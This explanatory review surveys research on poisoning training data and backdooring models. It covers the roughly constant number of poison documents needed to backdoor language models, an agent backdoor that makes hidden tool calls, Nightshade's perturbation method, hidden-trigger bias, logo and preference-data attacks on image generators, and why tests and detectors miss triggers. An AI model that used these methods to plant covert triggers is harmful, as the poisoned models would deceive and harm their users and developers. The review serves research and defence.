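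*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) concludes that an attacker needs about the same number of poison samples to attack a language model no matter how large its training set is. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. To plant a backdoor, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by random gibberish.

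One hundred poisoned documents weren't enough to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough in language models of every size tested, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 13-billion-weight model, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the training tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads.

The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and the same number of poisoned documents had a similar effect. The result therefore doesn't seem to depend on larger models learning more from each example, which could have made up for their extra clean text. When the team fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful questions only after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also had little effect on the attack.

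*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, presents it as a general finding about data poisoning that the number of poison samples matters, rather than their share of the training data. That seems too broad for image generators. The language-model attacks all use a trigger, and clean text presumably contains almost nothing about what should follow it, so a developer can add billions of clean documents without contradicting the poison. An attack on an image generator can target an ordinary word such as "dragon", and more clean data then brings more captions that contradict the poison by pairing the word with actual pictures of dragons.

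The results for language models and image generators are compatible if an attack needs some minimum number of samples for the model to learn anything at all, plus enough to outweigh whatever clean data contradicts them:

$$P \approx P_0 + r f N$$

Here $P_0$ is the minimum and $r$ is the ratio of poison to related clean data, about 0.02 for the optimized image poison. For a trigger that never occurs in clean data, $f$ is zero and only $P_0$ remains. For "dragon" in a set of 600 million, the second term is over 12,000 and $P_0$ hardly matters. This formula is only a way to reconcile the findings, and nobody seems to have tested it. If it is right, planting a trigger would stay equally easy as image datasets grow, while attacking an ordinary concept would keep getting harder.

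An experiment by Jang and colleagues fits this reasoning. They wanted Stable Diffusion XL to add a logo to pictures of all kinds without a trigger, and they tested the attack with 25, 50 and 100 percent of the fine-tuning images poisoned. A low share of poison was enough when they put the logo only on backpacks or added a trigger to the captions. Images with the logo on backpacks only have to outweigh the clean images that show backpacks, not all the clean images.

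Even for triggers, the fixed number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on what the model is meant to do. Souly and colleagues tested a narrow range of backdoors and leave open whether more complex behavior needs more poisoned data. *SilentCall* (2026) suggests that it does. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, as an agent that makes hidden tool calls when it sees a trigger. Across 161 training runs, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share. But no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, and success became common only from about 1,000. In the smallest training set, 750 examples made up 49 percent of the data.

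How much poisoned data an attack needs also depends on how well the poison is designed. *TooBad* (2026) describes a backdoor for diffusion models with a computer-optimized trigger. It worked 68 percent of the time with 0.2 percent of the training data poisoned, and 93 percent of the time with 1 percent poisoned. The older methods in the comparison had a success rate of zero at every poisoning rate up to 1 percent. Because the study reports shares, we can't tell from it whether poisoning a larger dataset would take more images or the same number.

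The figure of 250 documents has no obvious equivalent in images. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, while a poison sample for an image generator is one picture with a caption. If the number of samples needed to poison an image generator is also constant, finding that number would take an experiment like the one on language models.

### Tests closer to full size

The largest image-poisoning experiments are on models like CLIP rather than on image generators. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), three poisoned samples among 3 million made a model put one chosen picture into a chosen wrong category 40 percent of the time. Earlier attacks on semi-supervised learning, which uses both labeled and unlabeled data, had required poisoning a share of the data a thousand times larger.

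Later researchers cite this paper for the idea that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the dataset, but its own comparison between datasets is less clear. The paper describes a dataset five times as large as not much harder to poison, though 15 poisoned samples worked only 20 percent of the time. But 15 samples among 15 million are the same share as three among 3 million, and if only the number mattered, 15 should have worked at least as well as three. The two datasets also differ in content, so the comparison can't show whether number or share matters more.

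*ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) offers better support for the view that the number of poisoned samples matters, not only their share. Researchers poisoned captions in CLIP's training data and enlarged the dataset while keeping the poisoned share fixed. The attack's success rate rose rapidly once there were enough poisoned samples, then leveled off. In attacks on single images, it stopped improving at 35 samples per image.

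Carlini and colleagues tested poisoning at the largest scale. Their attacks on OpenCLIP mostly succeeded, although they replaced only 0.00025 percent of the images in LAION-400M. This shows that hundreds of millions of clean images don't by themselves stop an attacker. But the goal was to mislead the model about one particular picture. Hardly any of the clean data concerns that picture, so the poisoned images had little clean data to outweigh, much as with a trigger. Making the same model wrong about dogs in general would be a different task, because many clean images show dogs.

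No published experiment seems to have poisoned an image generator during a training run on billions of images, and nobody is known to have done so outside a laboratory. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a paper on another way to corrupt these models, describes existing attacks on text-to-image models as mostly limited to fine-tuning. Shan and colleagues and Wu and colleagues did poison models trained from scratch, but they used at most a million image-text pairs, while Midjourney reports using more than a thousand times as many images.

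Cost is the main obstacle to checking whether the 2 percent relation holds at full size. Wu and colleagues trained only one model from scratch because even that took ten days on a single high-end graphics processor. A full-size test would take several complete training runs with different amounts of poison. At the $600,000 that Shan and colleagues give for the first Stable Diffusion, three runs would cost $1.8 million.

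## How does Nightshade corrupt a concept with few images?

Plain mislabeling took 500 to 1,000 poison samples per concept in the experiments above. Nightshade achieved similar success rates with 50 to 200. Its poison samples all push the model in the same direction, which genuine training images don't do.

### Why ordinary images partly cancel out

Every training image changes the network's weights a little. Three genuine images whose captions mention a dog might show a terrier on a beach, a cartoon poodle, and a Labrador half hidden behind a sofa. All three teach the model something about the word "dog", but they also change the weights in ways related to sand, cartoon outlines or sofas, and these changes often conflict. Shan and colleagues argue that a model therefore learns a concept more slowly from genuine images than from consistent ones.

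In a made-up example with a single weight, five genuine images change the weight by +3, −2, +4, −1 and +1, which adds up to +5. Five poison samples that each change it by −2 add up to −10. The poison has the larger total effect, although its individual changes are slightly smaller than the genuine ones, which average 2.2 in size. The real process is far more complicated, since Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) has 2.6 billion weights.

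This explanation comes from Nightshade's designers, and the evidence for it is indirect. Glaze's method also shifts an image's features, but it needed about 800 samples to attack a base model successfully.

### Making the images

The attacker needs an open text-to-image model and a collection of genuine image-caption pairs about the target concept. To turn "dog" into "cat", the attacker then works in three steps:

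1. Choose the captions. The attacker uses the open model's text encoder to rank the captions by how closely their vectors point in the same direction as the vector for "dog", and draws at random from the top 5,000. This favors captions that are mainly about dogs over those that mention one in passing. The random draw keeps a developer from repeating the selection.
2. Generate typical pictures of the destination concept. The attacker prompts the open model with "a photo of cat". For a style, the prompt would be "a painting in style of cubism". Shan and colleagues call the results anchor images.
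3. Alter the genuine pictures. Each chosen caption came with a real picture of a dog. The attacker pairs that picture with one of the anchor images and computes a perturbation that brings its features close to the anchor's.

The third step solves this problem:

$$\min_{\delta}\; D\big(F(x_t+\delta),\,F(x^a)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| < p$$

Here $x_t$ is the genuine dog picture with caption $t$, and $\delta$ is the perturbation added to its pixels. The anchor image, the generated cat, is $x^a$. $F$ is the open model's image feature extractor, which in Stable Diffusion is the encoder that compresses pictures into latents. $D$ is the distance between two sets of features, so a small value means that the network extracts similar features from the altered dog and the generated cat. The limit on visible change is $p$.

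To measure visible change, the team uses LPIPS, a score that estimates how different two pictures look to a person, and sets $p$ to 0.07. In practice, they replace the strict limit with a penalty:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|F(x_t+\delta)-F(x^a)\|_2^2 + \alpha \cdot \max\big(\|\delta\|_{LPIPS}-p,\;0\big)$$

The second term is zero while the change stays within the limit. It grows with the excess beyond that, and $\alpha$ sets how fast. The team ran 500 optimization steps per picture, which took 94 seconds on average on an Nvidia Titan RTX graphics card. At that speed, 100 poison samples take a little over two and a half hours.

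The finished picture is clean-label poison, and its perturbation mainly serves to hide the mismatch with the caption. In *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) compared Nightshade images with generated pictures that had the wrong captions, and found that the mislabeled pictures did more damage to the model overall. This suggests that Nightshade's strength comes from the first two steps and that hiding the mismatch reduces it.

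### Results on four models

Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade on the model they trained from scratch with 1 million text-image pairs, and on three models they updated with new data: Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd, an open model with a different architecture. Each update used 100,000 clean pairs according to the paper's main text, but 50,000 according to its appendix. They attacked 91 objects and 30 art styles, and chose each destination concept at random from the same group.

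The Nightshade paper measured the attack's success in two ways. The first was the same CLIP test used for the mislabeled pictures, with the 91 objects or 30 styles as the possible labels. Clean models failed this test less than 8 percent of the time. In the second, 185 participants each rated 20 images on a five-point scale by how accurately the prompt described them. Either of the two lowest ratings counted as a successful attack.

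The attack succeeded about 70 to 80 percent of the time with 50 poison samples, and more than 84 percent of the time on all four models with 200. The paper's tests of SDXL with 200 samples gave rates from 91 to 96 percent. More elaborate prompts made little difference. The attack succeeded on SDXL 89 to 91 percent of the time when the prompt put the dog in the Amazon rainforest, showed it from behind, or asked for it in blue or in the style of Van Gogh. The rate was still above 80 percent for prompts of more than 30 words, modeled on examples from Midjourney's showcase.

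An attack can succeed on the CLIP test without producing the destination concept, since a garbled image also counts. The test also misses some damage, such as six-legged dogs that CLIP accepted as dogs. Of the images that CLIP accepted as correct, study participants found only 40 percent usable after 25 poison samples and 20 percent after 50.

Fifty samples are a substantial number relative to the update. An update of 100,000 pairs contains about 160 related clean images, so the samples are nearly a third as many. If the appendix gives the correct update size, they are more than half as many.

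Ding and colleagues, who work in the same laboratory, report a result that is hard to reconcile with the high success rates. They updated Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 text-image pairs that included 40 Nightshade images for each of 100 concepts. The updated model's images for those concepts matched the prompt 81 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the clean model. If 50 samples succeed 70 to 80 percent of the time, we would expect 40 to cause a much larger drop.

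Ding and colleagues used a different base model and attacked all the concepts at once. They counted an image as correct if its CLIP similarity to the prompt passed a fixed threshold, which seems lenient. In their tests of Stable Diffusion 2.1, 72 to 85 percent of the poisoned models' images passed, even though many were only a single block of color. Still, the gap between the two tests' results suggests that Nightshade's success with few poisoned images depends a good deal on the setup.

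### Spread to related words

A user might try to get around the poison by asking for a "big puppy" instead of a dog. This often fails, because the poison also affects words with similar vectors. Shan and colleagues measured how often SDXL failed on other concepts, depending on how far their vectors were from the poisoned one:

| Distance from poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | 100 samples | 200 samples | 300 samples |
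|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The Nightshade paper treats two concepts as related in meaning if the distance between them is under 4.8. The poison also affects concepts well beyond that distance, and more poison extends its reach. But most concepts are more than 9 away from the poisoned one, and poisoned SDXL failed on them no more often than a clean model.

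Poison also spreads between related concepts in ways that the distance between words doesn't explain. When the team poisoned "fantasy art", the model also failed on "a painting by Michael Whelan", a fantasy illustrator, though the prompt doesn't mention fantasy. Van Gogh's style was unaffected. The team then tested 195 artists associated with 28 styles. After 200 poison samples against a style, prompts that named only an artist associated with it failed 91 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the model. Poisoning "cubism" therefore also disrupts requests for a painting by Picasso.

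This spread is useful to artists who use Nightshade as protection, and they can increase it. In a variant of the attack, the team chose captions close in meaning to the target concept, whether or not they contained the word itself. With 200 samples, the failure rate for concepts at a distance of 3 to 6 rose from 79 to 90 percent, while the rate for the target concept fell by only two percentage points.

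### Many attacks on one model

Attacks on different concepts can work on the same model at once. Shan and colleagues poisoned a model with 100 samples that turned "dog" into "cat" and 100 that turned "fantasy art" into "impressionism". When a prompt contained both "dog" and "fantasy art", the model produced a cat in an impressionist-like style.

Poisoning hundreds of concepts makes the model worse at generating images in general. The team poisoned randomly chosen nouns with 100 samples each and had the model generate 20,000 images from the captions of MSCOCO, a standard collection of photographs. They used CLIP to compute an alignment score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt (higher is better). They also computed FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares the features of the generated images as a group with those of real photographs (lower is better).

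| Concepts poisoned | SDXL alignment | SDXL FID | From-scratch alignment | From-scratch FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 15.0 | 0.31 | 17.2 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 28.5 | 0.29 | 22.5 |
| 250 | 0.24 | 39.6 | 0.27 | 29.3 |
| 500 | 0.21 | 47.4 | 0.24 | 36.1 |
| 1,000 | – | – | 0.22 | 44.2 |

Random noise scores 0.20 and 49.4, so SDXL was nearly useless after 500 attacks. After 250, it already scored worse than AttnGAN, a 2017 image generator, which scores 0.26 and 35.5. By then it also gave visibly worse pictures for prompts that nobody had attacked, such as "a person" or "a painting".

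These attacks used many poison samples. Attacking 250 concepts in SDXL involved 25,000 poison samples alongside 100,000 clean pairs, so poison made up a fifth of the data used to update the model. With 500 concepts, it made up a third. The model trained from scratch is more worrying for developers. It took 500 attacks to degrade it about as much as 250 degraded SDXL, but those 50,000 poison samples were only about 5 percent of its training data.

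A full-size training set has nearly a million related clean images per concept, so 250 attacks at the 2 percent ratio would take many more poison samples, about 5 million. This is only a rough estimate, because the general decline may not follow the same ratio as a single attack.

### Why unrelated prompts suffer

Shan and colleagues suggested that different concepts share coarse features, such as the rough shape of a medium-sized animal, and that poison damages these shared features too. Ding and colleagues developed a fuller explanation based on cross-attention, the mechanism that connects words with parts of the picture. In single-concept tests, after they poisoned "bird" with pictures of chandeliers, the area the model linked to the word "bird" had the outline of a chandelier. When they poisoned "fish" instead, "bird" still worked normally.

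Ding and colleagues treat training as the task of matching two networks of points, one for captions and one for images, with the training pairs as known matches. One poisoned concept adds a few wrong matches, which the model can learn as they are. Hundreds of poisoned concepts add many conflicting matches. "Bird" is now matched with both birds and chandeliers, "apple" with both apples and hats, and the conflicts spread to words close in meaning to any of these. The researchers conjecture that the model can't learn so many conflicting matches and instead learns a weighted average of them, which doesn't resemble any particular thing.

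They measure the problem with a quantity called alignment difficulty. For one image $x$ and its caption $y$, it is

$$AD(x,y)=0.8\,D_{img:txt}(x,y)+0.2\,D_s(x,y)$$

$$D_s(x,y)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\big|D_{img}(x,x_k)-D_{txt}(y,y_k)\big|$$

The first term, $D_{img:txt}$, is the distance between the image and its caption, which is large for a mislabeled picture. The second compares the pair with all $N$ pairs $(x_k, y_k)$ in the training data. It is large when similar images have very different captions, or when similar captions have very different images. The researchers chose the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and report that equal weights led to the same conclusion.

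They prove that, if genuine concepts are well separated, an attacker can arrange the poison so that the difficulty rises with the number of poisoned concepts. They don't prove that this makes a model collapse. For that they rely on experiments, in which they updated Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 pairs with 40 poison samples per concept and asked it for 1,000 different concepts. The table shows how many of its images both matched the prompt and looked good enough, according to automatic scores:

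| Concepts poisoned | Poison in the update | Usable, mislabeled pictures | Usable, Nightshade images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| 100 | 8% | 58% | 66% |
| 250 | 20% | 42% | 55% |
| 500 | 40% | 36% | 47% |

With 250 or 500 concepts poisoned, the model's images matched prompts for unpoisoned concepts about as rarely as prompts for poisoned ones. Images for other concepts worsened almost equally whether the researchers mislabeled pictures for the 500 most frequent nouns or for 500 less frequent ones.

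Two further experiments support the idea that the damage comes from many concepts being entangled. On CIFAR10, which has only ten categories, the model stayed fairly accurate on unpoisoned categories however many of the others the team poisoned. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, the team updated a model with images from 100 of them. Its accuracy on unpoisoned categories fell from 74 percent to 57 percent when 50 of these were poisoned, and to 19 percent when all 100 were.

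Alignment difficulty is a less reliable guide, because it tracks the damage within each kind of poison but not between kinds. Nightshade images for 500 concepts gave a difficulty of 0.465, slightly below the 0.470 for mislabeled pictures of 100 concepts, yet they left fewer usable images (47 percent against 58). This is probably because the researchers computed the distances from CLIP's features, which Nightshade's perturbations hardly change. If so, the measure misses much of what the image generator learns from those pictures.

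### Models the attacker can't inspect

In the main tests, the attacker computed the perturbations with the feature extractor of the model under attack. Against a closed model, an attacker has to use an open model's extractor instead and hope that the poison transfers. Shan and colleagues tried every combination of their four models, with 200 poison samples each. The table shows the success rates:

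| Attacker's model | On the from-scratch model | On Stable Diffusion 2 | On SDXL | On DeepFloyd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From-scratch model | 96% | 76% | 72% | 79% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 87% | 87% | 78% | 86% |
| SDXL | 90% | 85% | 91% | 90% |
| DeepFloyd | 87% | 81% | 80% | 90% |

The average is 91 percent when the two models are the same and 83 percent when they differ. Poison made with SDXL transferred best, reaching at least 85 percent on every other model. The team thinks this is because SDXL is a better model and extracts more general features, so artists would benefit from using the best open model available.

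Wu and colleagues expect much worse transfer, because an effective perturbation requires knowledge of the target model's feature space. They make this claim when explaining why they developed their own attack on captioners. In their tests, perturbations made for one captioner fooled others less than 1 percent of the time, until the team computed them against eight image encoders at once. But captioners and image generators process pictures differently, so this result doesn't refute the earlier table.

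Both teams could be right if transfer depends on how similar the encoders are. According to Ding and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 share an encoder, and SDXL's has the same architecture with newly trained weights. That may be part of why poison passes so easily between Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL. DeepFloyd is evidence against this, since poison made with SDXL worked on it 90 percent of the time despite its different architecture. A closed model with an unrelated encoder could still be much harder to poison, but these experiments don't include one.

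### Outside tests and newer models

Shan, Ding and Wu published these papers with the same University of Chicago laboratory. It is unclear whether any outside group has repeated the central experiment by poisoning a base model with Nightshade images. A later paper can appear to confirm a result when it only cites it. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), for example, describes how poison for "dog" spreads to "wolf" and "puppy", but credits the finding to Shan and colleagues.

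*Customization under Fire* (2026) includes Nightshade as one of seven attacks compared in an experiment. The paper is about LoRAs, small add-ons that people download to give a model a new style or character. The researchers made their poisoned LoRAs with Dreamshaper, a popular model from a sharing site. Training a LoRA is closer to a user's fine-tuning than to a developer's work on a base model, so this experiment can't show whether the Chicago results hold up.

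The Nightshade tests by Shan and Ding don't cover two newer models, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3. FLUX removes noise with a transformer, whereas earlier Stable Diffusion models use a type of network called a U-Net. Wu and colleagues poisoned FLUX successfully, which shows that this design doesn't protect a model from mismatched image-caption pairs, but they didn't use Nightshade to make their poison.

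A Nightshade image becomes such a pair only if its perturbation also misleads FLUX's own encoder. FLUX would then probably learn the wrong association as readily as it did from the mislabeled pictures. Otherwise, the developer gets another correctly captioned picture of a dog.

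## Can poisoning plant hidden triggers, brands or biases?

A model that draws cats when people ask for dogs is easy to notice. An advertiser or propagandist needs a model that works normally for almost every prompt and adds something for a few. Researchers have planted such behaviour in open models many times, nearly always while fine-tuning them. How realistic an attack is depends mostly on what the attacker has to control. From least to most control, this can be:

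- images that a developer may collect from the web
- a dataset that other people download to fine-tune a model
- preference data, which records which of two pictures people liked better
- the model's weights

An outsider could in principle get images into the training data of a closed model such as Midjourney by posting them on the web, and could perhaps get picture pairs into a closed model's preference data through a rating service. Poisoned fine-tuning sets and altered weights mainly threaten people who download shared datasets and models.

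### Biases that still match the prompt

Naseh and colleagues list web crawling as one way to deliver their poisoned data. They chose pairs of ordinary words as triggers, such as "president" and "writing", and planted a feature that the prompt doesn't specify, such as a bald head and a red tie. They used GPT-4 to write prompts that included the feature and Midjourney to generate the images, then removed the feature from the captions, which left them accurate but incomplete.

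The team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and Stable Diffusion 2 on 400 such images per trigger. They added 400 clean images for each trigger word on its own, so that the model would learn to react only when both words appeared together. With one fixed prompt per trigger, such as "a doctor reading a book", about 94 percent of the pictures showed the planted feature. The next table shows the results for five of the six triggers with 300 varied prompts each, which is closer to normal use.

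| Trigger words | Planted feature | Model | Clean model | Poisoned model | Poisoned model, one trigger word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| president, writing | bald, red tie | SDXL | 12.0% | 64.6% | 9.8% |
| Chinese, eating | old person | SDXL | 43.9% | 68.8% | 36.2% |
| professor, cinematic | woman | SDXL | 8.6% | 68.5% | 48.8% |
| doctor, reading | dark skin | SD 2 | 18.2% | 80.8% | 32.6% |
| Einstein, writing | top hat | SD 2 | 6.9% | 47.4% | 9.9% |

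The success rates should be compared with how often the clean model produces the same features. Clean SDXL drew an old person in 44 percent of the pictures of Chinese people eating, so the attack added only 25 percentage points there. The "professor" trigger also had an effect when the prompt contained just one of its two words, with the feature appearing in 49 percent of the pictures, compared with 15 percent for the clean model.

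When the team enlarged the training data to 200,000 images and kept 400 poison images, or 0.2 percent, the bias stayed well above the clean model's level. This is probably because few ordinary captions mention a doctor reading, so few clean images counteract the poison. The team had to generate its pictures because even LAION-400M contains too few that combine the trigger words with the planted features.

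Of the attacks in this section, this one seems the most plausible against a closed model. It needs only ordinary-looking pictures with accurate captions, not perturbations designed for an encoder the attacker doesn't know. But 200,000 images is far fewer than the billion that Midjourney reports, and the team assumed that the attacker knows the type of model and can test the poison on it. A developer that writes its own captions might also mention the red tie. The model would then learn to associate the tie with those words instead of the trigger.

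### Copying a picture from its parts

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*, imagine a copyright owner who wants to sue a developer and needs the developer's model to reproduce a picture that the developer never knowingly trained it on. Their attack, SilentBadDiffusion, divides the picture into about five elements and builds new images around each one, with captions that name the element. A painting of a dragon above a ruined tower might become dozens of different scenes that contain either that dragon or that tower. No poison image is similar enough to the original to count as a copy under the team's automatic test. After training on these images, the model puts the elements back together when a prompt names them all.

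The team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and attacked 20 pictures from each of two collections. With 10 percent poison, the trigger prompt produced a copy 33 percent of the time for Pokémon pictures and 48 percent for Midjourney pictures. The team then kept an average of 118 poison images and added clean ones:

| Clean images | Share of poison | Generated images that were copies |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.3% | 25.2% |
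| 10,000 | 1.2% | 15.7% |
| 30,000 | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| 60,000 | 0.2% | 1.1% |

This is evidence that a fixed number of poisoned samples isn't enough for every trigger, although it was for the language models described earlier. The trigger here consists of ordinary phrases, so clean images with similar captions may dilute it.

A rate of 1 percent could still be enough for this attacker, who can generate 100 pictures and take the one copy to court. But if the decline continues, 118 images would have no measurable effect among a billion. Wang and colleagues suggest delivering the images by buying expired domains and changing the captions, but buying a domain gives no control over the captions. The buyer would have to post the images on new pages and hope that a crawler finds them. The team told OpenAI and Midjourney about its preliminary results, and both acknowledged them.

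### Shared datasets and add-ons

The Silent Branding attack by Jang and colleagues puts a logo into pictures without any trigger. It works because a model tends to reproduce whatever recurs in its training images, even if no caption mentions it. In their first demonstration, the team trained SDXL on pictures that all contained the same toy, and the model then drew the toy into a campfire scene.

When a quarter of the fine-tuning images were poisoned, the logo appeared in 10.5 percent of SDXL's pictures after training on a general collection and 14 percent after training on tarot cards. When every image was poisoned, it appeared in 45 and 40 percent, respectively. An outsider can't supply a quarter of a base model's training data, so without a trigger, the attack remains a threat to people who download a ready-made dataset.

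When the team put the logo only on backpacks, poisoning 5 percent of the training data gave a rate of 48.5 percent, and poisoning 1 percent gave 8.5 percent. Adding the phrase "4K, high quality" to the captions of the poisoned images worked about as well, and many people already use those words in their prompts.

A logo can also pass from one model to another. The team fine-tuned a clean model on pictures from a poisoned one, and the clean model then drew the logo too. A developer that scrapes AI-generated pictures could therefore collect branded ones that nobody posted to poison a model, though they would still have to be common enough in its training data to have this effect.

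ControlNets are add-ons that let a user guide a picture with a second image, such as an outline. In *Losing Control*, Lapid and Dubin (2025) hid the trigger in that second image. They poisoned 1, 5 or 10 percent of the 1,000 images used to train ControlNets for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2, so that a company logo in the outline would produce a pornographic picture whatever the prompt. The attack worked 64 to 100 percent of the time. With only ten poisoned images, it worked about 90 percent of the time on a set of everyday objects.

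The base model stays unchanged, so inspecting it would not reveal the attack. Lapid and Dubin assume that people download ready-made ControlNets from sites such as Hugging Face, which hosted over 1,100 of them. The trigger is easier to notice than the paper suggests, since the logo covers a tenth of the image. Someone also has to get the logo into the user's outline.

### Preference data

Many developers now add a last stage of training in which people compare pairs of pictures and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *The Alignment Illusion* describes BadReward, an attack on this stage. The attacker submits a prompt and two pictures, one visibly worse than the other, so that raters choose the better one. The attacker has slightly altered the better picture so that an image encoder extracts features close to those of a picture with the target concept. For the trigger "CEO", the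 raters see an ordinary CEO, but the encoder extracts features resembling those of a bald one.

The researchers tested two ways of using the preferences. In Flow-GRPO, a separate reward model learns from the choices how to score pictures, and training then pushes the generator toward high scores. In Diffusion-DPO, the generator learns from the choices directly. They poisoned 2 percent of a public set of about 45,000 comparisons, which is roughly 900 pairs, and measured how often the target concept appeared:

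| Trigger and target concept | SDXL, DPO | SDXL, GRPO | SD 3.5, DPO | SD 3.5, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| traffic accident, blood | 52% | 61% | 41% | 93% |
| attractive lady, black skin | 88% | 52% | 88% | 68% |
| CEO, bald | 54% | 63% | 92% | 65% |
| fruit, strawberry | 79% | 86% | 97% | 90% |
| cat, anime style | 83% | 53% | 16% | 2% |
| old, eyeglasses | 97% | 84% | 92% | 88% |

The unpoisoned models showed the concept in 0 to 27 percent of pictures, and less than 10 percent in all but one case. On ordinary prompts, automatic scores for quality and prompt matching changed by less than 1 percent.

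The researchers also ran Nightshade and the bias attack by Naseh and colleagues as fine-tuning attacks on the same goals. BadReward did better in 7 of 12 comparisons and tied in one, but that counts the better of its two versions each time. Poisoning preferences seems about as effective as poisoning fine-tuning images. It has one advantage for an attacker, because preference training comes later and clean preference training can weaken poison from earlier stages. Stable Diffusion 3.5, poisoned to draw Donald Trump for "joker", did so less and less as the researchers trained it on clean preferences.

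The attacker has to get pictures into the rating process, which the researchers assume is possible but don't test. The attacker also has to know the reward model's encoder, which is often public, or, for DPO, the generator's own encoder. In a small check with 120 pairs, raters chose the poisoned picture 92 percent of the time.

It is unclear whether the best-known commercial generators are exposed to this attack. The researchers surveyed 14 models and found that the developers of five recent Chinese ones, including Qwen-Image and Seedream 4.0, report training them on preferences. The researchers marked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 as not using preference training, couldn't tell whether OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 uses it, and didn't include Midjourney.

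### Changing the weights

An attacker who can edit a model and upload it for others to download has the most freedom. *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) describes an early brand attack of this kind, in which altered models responded to "burger", "coffee" and "drink" with pictures of McDonald's, Starbucks and Coca-Cola products.

Most early triggers were fixed strings, such as an invisible character, a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "o", or a set phrase. In *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead used a meaning as the trigger, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden, however it is worded. They adjusted the parts of the cross-attention layers that turn caption vectors into keys and values, so that a description of this scene gives the same keys and values as a different prompt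 chosen by the attacker. They made the change using 11 wordings and tested it on 100 new ones. The attack succeeded every time on both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL.

Such a trigger can work even when a prompt only partly matches it. When the prompt left out the place, the planted picture still appeared 18 percent of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 30 percent on SDXL. Unrelated prompts never produced it.

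This attack requires white-box access, so we can infer little from it about what a stranger could do to Midjourney. Nightshade's poisoning of "dog" also affected "puppy", which suggests that the effects of poisoned images can also depend on a prompt's meaning, but nobody seems to have made a whole scene a trigger using poisoned data alone.

Someone who distributes an altered generator can still affect a closed image editor indirectly. Sun, Hon and colleagues (2026), in *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned*, trained a generator to leave a nearly invisible logo in its pictures. When a user later edits such a picture with another company's model, that model may draw the logo clearly. This happened in 32 percent of edited images on average, and in 44 percent when the attacker ran the image service and could place the logo directly. The edit request has to suit the brand. In one test with a hidden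 Mercedes-Benz logo, Gemini 2.5 Flash drew the logo 45 percent of the time when asked to add a car and 4 percent when asked to add a bag. The editor is not poisoned, so its developer could not detect the attack by inspecting its training data.

### Why testing can miss a trigger

Suppose that a share $q$ of users' prompts contains the affected words, and a developer tests $n$ prompts drawn from the same mix. The chance that at least one test contains them is

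$$1-(1-q)^n$$

In a hypothetical example, if "dog" appears in 0.5 percent of prompts and a trigger appears in one in a million, 1,000 test prompts have a 99.3 percent chance of including "dog" and a 0.1 percent chance of including the trigger.

Systematic testing helps find single-word triggers but quickly becomes impractical for pairs of words. Checking 1,000 nouns with 20 pictures each would take 20,000 pictures. Checking each noun paired with each of 1,000 verbs and adjectives would take 20 million.

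The developer would also have to recognize the problem. A test of whether pictures match their prompts would catch a cat in place of a dog, but not a bald president writing a letter. In the experiment by Naseh and colleagues, the poisoned and clean versions of SDXL had almost the same prompt-matching scores for that trigger, 19.7 and 19.8 respectively. The developer would have to compare many pictures to see that baldness and red ties had become five times as common.

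A rare trigger is less useful to an attacker because few users will ever type it. Naseh and colleagues therefore chose word pairs that people use naturally, though this also makes accidental discovery more likely. The copyright owner doesn't face this trade-off, because only the owner needs to type the trigger.

Another approach is to check each prompt as a user submits it. Chen and colleagues tried four detectors that do this. Three look for signs of a trigger inside the model, while UFID changes the prompt slightly and checks whether the generated pictures stay unusually similar. The table shows the share of prompts each one flagged, with VillanDiffusion as an example of an older attack:

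| Detector | Clean model | VillanDiffusion | Semantic trigger, one planted object | Semantic trigger, several objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaviT2I | 10% | 99% | 34% | 12% |
| UFID | 19% | 86% | 16% | 20% |
| T2IShield (FTT) | 11% | 97% | 100% | 26% |
| T2IShield (CDA) | 5% | 69% | 98% | 2% |

When the attack planted several objects, three of the detectors flagged the backdoor about as often as they raised false alarms on a clean model. This is largely due to what the attack draws, because the two versions of T2IShield look for unusually uniform attention patterns, which a single planted object produces. They caught nearly every single-object case, even though the trigger had no fixed wording.

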